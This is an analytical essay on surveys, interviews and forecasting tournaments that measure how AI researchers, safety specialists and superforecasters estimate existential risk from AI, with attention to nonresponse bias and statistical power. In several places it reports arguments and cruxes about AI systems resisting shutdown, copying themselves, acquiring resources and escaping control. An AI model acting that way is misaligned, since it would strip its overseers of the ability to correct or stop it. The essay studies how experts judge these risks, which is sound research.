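Vael Gates did this in February and March 2022, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. In the invitation, Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general and did not mention AI safety, so it was less likely than Field's recruitment to attract people who already cared about the subject. The interviewees tended to be early in their careers. The median interviewee had started a PhD six years earlier and had an h-index of 8, and only three were full professors.

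Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI running a company and then presented two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The instrumental incentives argument was that such systems will have reason to stop people from limiting them or shutting them down, which is also dangerous.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the argument about incentives, 55 called that one valid. These shares of about 60% are generous because the analysis counted anyone who ever accepted an argument as accepting it, even if they also rejected it. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, since 58 called it invalid at some point (55 + 58 − 95 = 18). One person classified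 most of the responses, without a systematic second check.

The other 40 people heard the alignment argument and never accepted it, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain scepticism. Some of those who raised objections expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or to catch failures in testing. Others pointed out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. The most common replies to the argument about incentives were that nobody would give a system an objective that made it resist shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem.

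Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for characteristics that predicted whether researchers would accept the arguments. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were more likely to accept them, an effect that Gates calls weak but fairly robust. Of the roughly 39 interviewees who had heard of AI alignment, about 25 (64%) accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30 of the roughly 57 who had not (53%). The standard error of that difference is about 10 percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. Having heard of AI safety, a broader and better-known term, had a correlation of 0.19 with accepting the alignment argument (p = 0.07).

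These interviews are the best available comparison of safety familiarity with general experience, because Gates had data on both for most of the same people. The results for experience were mixed:

- People who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index than those who rejected at least one. But a few very highly cited people can raise an average, and a correlation based on the order of the h-indices rather than their size did not reach statistical significance.
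- Neither professional rank nor years since starting a PhD had a statistically significant correlation with accepting the arguments. With around 80 people, only a correlation stronger than about 0.22 would have been significant.
- Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37, p = 0.002).

University rank looks like the best predictor, but Gates and a colleague calculated at least 366 correlations between respondents' characteristics and their answers. If none of these relationships were real, we would still expect about 18 correlations to have p-values below 0.05, and 17 did. There would also be about an even chance of at least one reaching p = 0.002.

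The interviews do not show that familiarity predicts agreement better than experience does. Familiarity had a correlation of 0.19 with agreement, and the correlations for experience could have been just as large without being statistically significant. Familiarity and experience are also hard to separate, because senior researchers were more likely to have heard of AI alignment (a correlation of 0.27).

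An outside analysis of AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which Gates looked at but did not independently check, found that early-career researchers were more worried than senior ones on three questions. Two of these concerned whether respondents gave bad outcomes from AI at least a 5% chance. This matches the lower concern among veterans in the 2023 wave. In Gates's own interviews, the people who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger. But the interviews measured whether people accepted an argument, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

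### Estimates among people who work on AI risk

People who study AI risk for a living are at the other extreme of familiarity. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, sent two questions to about 117 of them. The recipients included people at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied.

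Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for too little technical safety research and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. A year later, conference authors gave a median answer of 10% to the loss-of-control version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The gap is large, but the questions are not equivalent, since a future can lose most of its value without anyone dying or being disempowered.

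People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to take jobs working on it, so Bensinger's sample would give high estimates even if reading the arguments had never changed anyone's mind. He also suggested that knowing his pessimistic views may have influenced respondents.

The answers varied widely among these specialists. One respondent gave 2% for both questions, while another gave 68% and 63%. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the mean was 80% among the five respondents from MIRI and 28% among the 22 who named another employer. All of these people knew the arguments well, so the difference must come from something else, such as how they judged the arguments, whom they worked with or which organization hired them.

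Another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organizations at about the same time. It asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse, which should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's narrower question. But the answers were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The team also offered a list of probabilities with many more options below 10% than above 90%, which may have encouraged low answers. Estimates of what AI safety researchers think therefore depend heavily on who replies and how the question is asked.

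### Does knowledge cause concern?

At least three explanations could account for a link between familiarity and worry. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, concern may lead people to read about the subject, or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from a community they join, such as a research group, a fellowship or a circle of friends. AI Impacts found that people who had thought more about the subject gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This finding is consistent with all three explanations.

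A survey that questions researchers only once cannot show whether learning safety arguments changed their views on risk. Suppose a doctoral student knows all four of Field's safety terms and puts the risk of extinction at 20%. She may have read a paper on instrumental convergence and changed her mind. She may instead have been frightened by a new model and then looked for papers. Or she may have picked up both the terms and the views from flatmates who work on AI safety. Her survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

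The explanations make different predictions about other kinds of data:

| Explanation | Teach the arguments to a random half of a group | Follow the same people over several years | Compare people within one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge raises concern | The taught half becomes more worried and stays so | Learning comes before worry | Those who know more worry more |
| Concern leads to study | No lasting difference | Worry comes before learning | Those who know more worry more |
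| A community supplies both | No lasting difference unless people also join | Both increase after joining | Little or no link |

The cleanest test of whether knowledge raises concern is to teach the arguments to a random half of participants, so that chance rather than interest decides who learns them. Following people over time can show whether concern led them to study the arguments or resulted from studying them, if researchers ask about both often enough to see which changed first. To isolate a community's influence, researchers would also need to record when people joined it and compare them with people who learned the same arguments elsewhere.

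Field ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked how much they agreed with the same nine statements before and after reading it. Three of the texts were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants liked Russell's text best. They were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

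Field takes this as a sign that people hold stable worldviews that resist persuasion. The experiment was too small to establish that. About 22 readers of each text continued to the end. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, a warning would have had to move its readers almost half a point more on a five-point scale than the WIRED article did to produce a clear result. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is unlikely to do that, even if a term of study could.

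Longer exposure seems to have more effect, though the evidence lacks a comparison group. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said yes, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. Almost all of those 12 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. But Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had changed. People who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often than those who had, and some of them may have become more confident that it was wrong.

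In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares measured the direction in which attendees' views changed. At the event, which took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026 and lasted about an hour, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used the plain wording of AI Impacts' extinction question, but they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and offered seven ranges of probability instead of a blank space.

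The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
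| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if arguments change minds mostly when people first hear them. The figure for self-described experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts react differently.

Before Soares spoke at the same event, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates than people who had heard little. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that knowledge raises concern, because if learning the arguments had a lasting effect, the well-informed should have arrived more worried.

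Self-selection in the audience may explain this. Suppose that in the general population, one in ten newcomers and four in ten well-read people put the risk at 40% or more, and only people this worried attend the talk. Newcomers and well-read people in the audience would then give similar estimates, even though well-read people in the general population are more worried. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, which suggests strong self-selection. The added assumption about unimpeded companies probably raised the answers too.

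Self-selection also limits what the increase can show, because people who choose to hear a speaker with a known message may be unusually open to it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give higher answers afterwards, although the poll was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If none of them changed their minds, the mean increase would be about 4 percentage points instead of 6. There was no comparison audience at a different lecture, and nobody asked the participants again weeks later. Soares also gave the lecture, wrote the book and co-wrote the study. Most of the audience were not AI researchers, who may be harder to persuade.

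At the event, hearing the arguments immediately raised risk estimates in a group that was already worried. Safety researchers may have become worried in some other way, and sceptical machine-learning researchers might respond differently to the arguments.

Some evidence also suggests that communities influence people's views. In Bensinger's survey, estimates differed greatly between employers, although all respondents knew the arguments. In Gates's interviews, specialists in computer vision were among the least likely to have heard of AI safety and tended to reject the arguments, while those in reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) were more likely to have heard of it and often accepted them. People may absorb the views of those around them, but they also choose their employers and specialities. Some laboratory staff told Field, Douglas and Krueger that people who believe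 the arguments are more likely to join.

An experiment large enough to settle part of the question would be feasible, since AI Impacts got more than a thousand researchers to answer its extinction question in both 2023 and 2024. It could randomly offer half of 1,000 volunteers a paid course on the safety literature, including the main objections, and the other half a course of the same length on another subject. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the organizers could detect an effect of about three points. Asking everyone again a year later would show whether any change lasted and whether the people who had been most worried at the start were the ones who kept reading.

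## Forecasting panels and the accuracy of experts

Suppose a large survey showed beyond doubt that AI researchers worry less the longer they have worked in the field. An outsider would still have to decide whether to worry less too, and that depends on how the veterans came to be calm. Let D mean that AI is dangerous, S that it is safe, and C that veterans are calm. Then

P(D | C) / P(S | C) = P(D) / P(S) × P(C | D) / P(C | S)

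An undecided outsider might start with a 50% estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous. If experience helps people recognize danger, a veteran researcher might have an 80% chance of being calm if AI is safe and a 40% chance if it is dangerous. Learning that a veteran is calm would then lower the outsider's estimate from 50% to 33%. But veterans may be calm either way, because they trained when few people took the question seriously. If the chance of calm is 80% in both cases, the outsider's estimate should stay at 50%.

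To estimate the last ratio in the formula, we need to know whether experts are accurate on questions like this one. Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence because they record each participant's estimate and, for some questions, who was right.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two group sizes the wrong way round, although her own tables list 88 superforecasters.)

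Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then revised them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

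Hadshar gives the final median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" includes any case where AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
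| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' 3% is slightly below the 5% to 10% medians in AI Impacts' surveys, which also counted permanent disempowerment, and about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' estimate was 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and 200 times for 2030, so in relative terms the groups disagreed most about the near future.

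Beliefs about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

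In the first, private stage, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. After four months of discussion, the difference had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimate, but it was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he does not put much weight on the change. The test that makes it statistically significant treats the forecasts as independent, and news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts more than the superforecasters.

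Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because a forecast for 2100 carries little risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

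The format may be partly to blame. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls that he often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his team consisted of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

### Does knowledge of AI explain the gap?

AI experts know more about AI than superforecasters do, but the two groups also differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement. About 42% of all the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between their forecasts may therefore reflect the movement's views rather than technical knowledge.

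Participants who gave AI a higher risk also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Knowing how neural networks work is no reason to expect a nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from differences in how fragile people think the world is in general.

The experts on other subjects were also more worried than the superforecasters. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.5%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.07%. Specialists may understand their subject's dangers better than generalists, or people who fear a danger may choose to specialize in it. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply bad at handling small probabilities.

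Recruitment could have distorted both medians. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suggests that the most alarmed experts may not have taken part because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Either absence would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

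### A longer argument between 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute next tested whether the two sides disagreed only because they misunderstood each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant subjects, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

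Karger estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end, yet their estimates hardly converged.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The best one for the concerned group was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would conclude that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance. Karger puts the initial gap between the groups at roughly 25 percentage points, and the participants expected even the best crux to close it by only about one point.

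On some questions, the groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being. Even so, many of the sceptics evidently expected the danger later rather than never. This matches the tournament, where the ratio between the groups' forecasts was largest for 2030 and smallest for 2100.

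The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the project cannot show how expertise affects people's estimates. However, the two sceptical experts show that someone with specialist knowledge can still give a very low estimate.

### Differences between professions

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows comparisons between different kinds of expert. Since June 2025 the institute has asked the same people for forecasts about AI, usually every month. When it reported the first three rounds, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, as were 54 of the economists.

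The institute compared every pair of professions on questions whose answers implied faster or slower AI progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The institute considers this similar to chance. The excess of 12 may mean little, because the same people answered many of the questions, so a few unusual panelists could affect many comparisons. Either way, any differences between the professions as groups must have been small or rare.

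This need not contradict the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which staff of the leading laboratories expected faster progress than academics did. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so laboratory staff could hold quite different views without making the industry group stand out. If those 20 gave an outcome a probability 20 percentage points higher than the other 56 did, the industry average would rise by only about five points.

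Those rounds concerned progress rather than danger, as did much of the round that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If superforecasters still worry much less about extinction than experts do, the reason cannot be that they expect AGI later.

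In the panel's next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly because of AI. The tournament used the same threshold, so comparing the answers can show whether the 2022 gap has lasted. A breakdown by profession would also test whether people who agree about AI progress disagree about its dangers.

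Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by MIT researchers in June 2026, used a far milder definition of catastrophe than the tournament. According to the trade publication IDM, an event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than the tournament's. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause such harm by 2030. IDM doesn't report separate results for academics, industry staff and officials, so its figures don't show whether background affects experts' judgments.

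### How well experts forecast

Specialists have a poor general record as forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. On average, they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past, and they were hardly more accurate within their own specialism than outside it. Savage and colleagues (2021) similarly noted that the true cost or performance of technologies has too often fallen outside the ranges experts forecast. Grace and colleagues cite both works as a reason for caution about their own survey.

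AI researchers might still forecast AI better than other people do. The tournament offers a test, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
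|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high. If the four outcomes had been independent, we could multiply the ratios and conclude that the evidence favours the experts' forecasts by

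2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1.

However, the four outcomes were far from independent, because they all depended on how quickly large language models improved. They are closer to one observation than to four, and one observation favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the superforecasters and the experts on each subject were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Tetlock's specialists had been less accurate than similar rules two decades earlier.

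More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk. When the institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates for 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given very similar short-term forecasts, so the outcomes would do little to show which group was right about 2100.

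The AI experts' advantage on the four measures is therefore real but narrow. It concerns what AI systems will be able to do. An estimate of extinction risk requires at least two further judgements:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI) × P(it escapes control, given that it exists) × P(it kills everyone, given that it escapes control)

This leaves out extinction through deliberate misuse, but it shows where expertise applies. AI researchers have a clear advantage on the first factor. They have some advantage on the second because they know how training shapes a system's behaviour, but that factor also depends heavily on whether companies hand over control of important systems and whether governments stop them. They have little advantage on the third, since even long experience of training language models gives no special knowledge of how an epidemic would reach a remote island. According to Hadshar,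 sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organize, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others pointed to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains.

The tournament's long-term forecasts support this division. AI experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar dates (2038 and 2050, respectively) for when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers. They disagreed much more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The AI experts gave this a 25% chance and the superforecasters 2% to 3%. That question is largely about how quickly businesses and governments would adopt AI, which economists study and most AI researchers do not.

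### An event that can be scored at most once

Weather forecasters learn from the results of thousands of forecasts. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, that forecaster's 30% estimates are reliable. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to compare the estimates with the outcome.

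Survival would hardly help either. The AI experts' median implies a 97% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' median implies 99.62%. If people are still here in 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' figure by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03 to 1,

which is almost nothing. To favour it by 20 to 1, humanity would have to survive about 112 such periods in a row, each with the same risk. In the meantime, a forecaster who says 0.38% and a colleague who says 3% can both claim to have been right every year.

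Accuracy on other questions can stand in for this missing record only if the same skill produces accuracy on those questions and on AI risk. Most of the superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within a year or two and for which the past was a useful guide, such as who would win an election. Karger notes that most research on forecasting uses questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and that there is very little evidence on whether anyone can distinguish a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone. They add that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often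 reach very different conclusions about risk.

For the tournament's long-run questions, the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest earned the highest scores. High scorers gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

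That is weak evidence for the sceptics, because the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Predicting what other people believe about extinction is a different skill from predicting whether it will happen, and the institute has not established that people who are good at the first are also good at the second over long periods.

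More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The outcome will provide more evidence of which group understood the pace of AI. On extinction by 2030, the forecasts were 0.0001% and 0.02%, so both groups will look equally right if humanity survives until then.

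## What these comparisons cannot show

Nobody can yet check estimates of extinction risk against the outcome, so anyone looking for a link between experience and concern can use only researchers' answers. Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not respond, and those who did had less experience, on average, than those who didn't.

### Who answers

For the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied.

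| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |

They call these differences small, but the non-respondents had 29% more years of experience, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 surveys. A few highly cited researchers can distort a mean citation count, so the mean of the logarithms better represents the typical researcher. It corresponds to roughly 365 citations for respondents and 600 for non-respondents.

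In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again found that respondents had lower h-indexes than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in academia, but saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

In 2023, 15% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses replied. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found that people in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, which implies a response rate of about 9%. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply (about 10%), women 66% and people in Asia 84%. They write in the abstract of the journal version that "most groups responded at similar rates", but the exceptions matter most for comparisons by experience, and they include citations and place of work. The team also knew when non-respondents had started their PhDs but not how long they had worked in their area, the measure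 associated with lower estimates of risk.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take a survey of AI researchers in 2023. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract "more junior people" because they don't have "tons of e-mail" to answer.

The shortage of eminent researchers hardly affects the overall results. If people with at least 1,000 citations made up 20% of respondents and were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, they made up 29% of the people invited. Among respondents with that many citations, 59.0% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents, so weighting them at 29% would raise the overall figure by about 0.1 percentage points. This correction assumes that the eminent researchers who replied think like those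 who didn't, which nobody has tested.

### Why some researchers decline

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, because not every researcher accepts that it will. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted careful analysis of each risk instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

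Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't address how the results are affected if people like Dietterich don't take part.

AI Impacts addresses possible self-selection in its answers to critics. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median answer to the extinction question was 5% both for respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of very advanced AI and for the whole sample.

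The last of these is the strongest argument, since people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to accept or refuse a survey because of their opinions on it. It is good evidence that committed worriers did not create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that refusals like Dietterich's did not affect it, because someone who has considered the case for existential risk and rejected it would not be among those who have barely thought about the subject. Dietterich also said the questions resembled those of previous years, so other sceptics may have recognized the survey and never opened it.

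In 2024 the organizers asked non-respondents why they had not taken part in the survey. Only 12 out of tens of thousands explained. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and the other mentioned long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. AI Impacts says this tiny poll could mean that about 10% of non-respondents had such motives, but considers that unlikely. Even if the 12 were typical of non-respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the share with such motives would run from 2% to 48%.

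### How far the missing answers could move the results

For the wording of the extinction question with the lowest share in 2023, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If 15% of the people invited replied and nothing is known about the other 85%, the share among everyone invited could be as low as

0.15 × 41% + 0.85 × 0% ≈ 6%

or as high as

0.15 × 41% + 0.85 × 100% ≈ 91%.

Nobody believes either extreme. They show how much of the result depends on an assumption about people who said nothing.

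Even two very unfavourable assumptions about who responded would together leave more than a quarter of these researchers at 10% or above. If the 2,778 respondents were 85% of those who looked at the questions, about 490 people looked and left. If all 490 would have answered below 10%, the share at 10% or above would fall from 41% to 35%. If, in addition, the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject all gave at least 10% and should not have been in the sample, the share would fall to 29%.

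That calculation leaves out the about 15,000 people who apparently never looked at the questions. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. If people who would answer 10% or more were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 32% instead of 41%. If everyone else were 1.5 times as likely to reply as they were, it would be 51%. Grace and colleagues found differences in response of about this size for citations and workplace.

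A low response rate is not a bias in itself. The error in a survey's mean is

error = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents),

where r is the response rate. If non-respondents would have given a mean 5 percentage points lower, a survey with a 15% response rate overstates the mean by 4.25 points, and one with a 60% response rate overstates it by 2. If the two groups think alike, the error is zero at any rate. For comparison, Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%.

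When comparing junior and senior researchers, the overall size of the error matters less than whether it differs between the two groups. If concerned researchers in both groups were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, the survey would overstate the share of concerned researchers in each group, but the gap between the groups would stay much the same. Suppose instead that 40% of each group is concerned, meaning they would answer 10% or more. Juniors reply at a rate of 20% whatever they think, but seniors are busier, so only 12% of the concerned ones and 8% of the others reply. Out of 1,000 seniors, 48 concerned people (12% of 400) and 48 others (8% of 600) would reply. The survey would then show that 50% of seniors and 40% of juniors are concerned, although the true share is 40% in both groups.

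If many senior sceptics refuse to answer surveys, as Dietterich did, the surveys overstate concern among veterans, and concern falls more steeply with time in the field than the 2023 results show. But if the most alarmed veterans are too busy working on the problem to respond, there may be no decline.

### What "not significant" leaves open

Most of the published comparisons by experience end with the words "no significant difference". That can mean either that the groups are alike or that the sample was too small to tell. Statisticians usually want a sample large enough to give a significant result 80% of the time when a difference of a given size is real. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is

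n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 follows from the 80% target and the usual 5% threshold for significance. Suppose 40% of one group give extinction a probability of at least 10%:

| Share in the other group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 42% | 9,490 |
| 45% | 1,530 |
| 50% | 385 |
| 60% | 95 |

Halving the difference between two groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The largest group to answer a single wording of the extinction question in 2023 had 1,321 people. If an analyst split that group in half by experience, a true difference of 40% versus 45% would produce a statistically significant result only about 45% of the time. A non-significant result would therefore be very weak evidence against a difference of that size.

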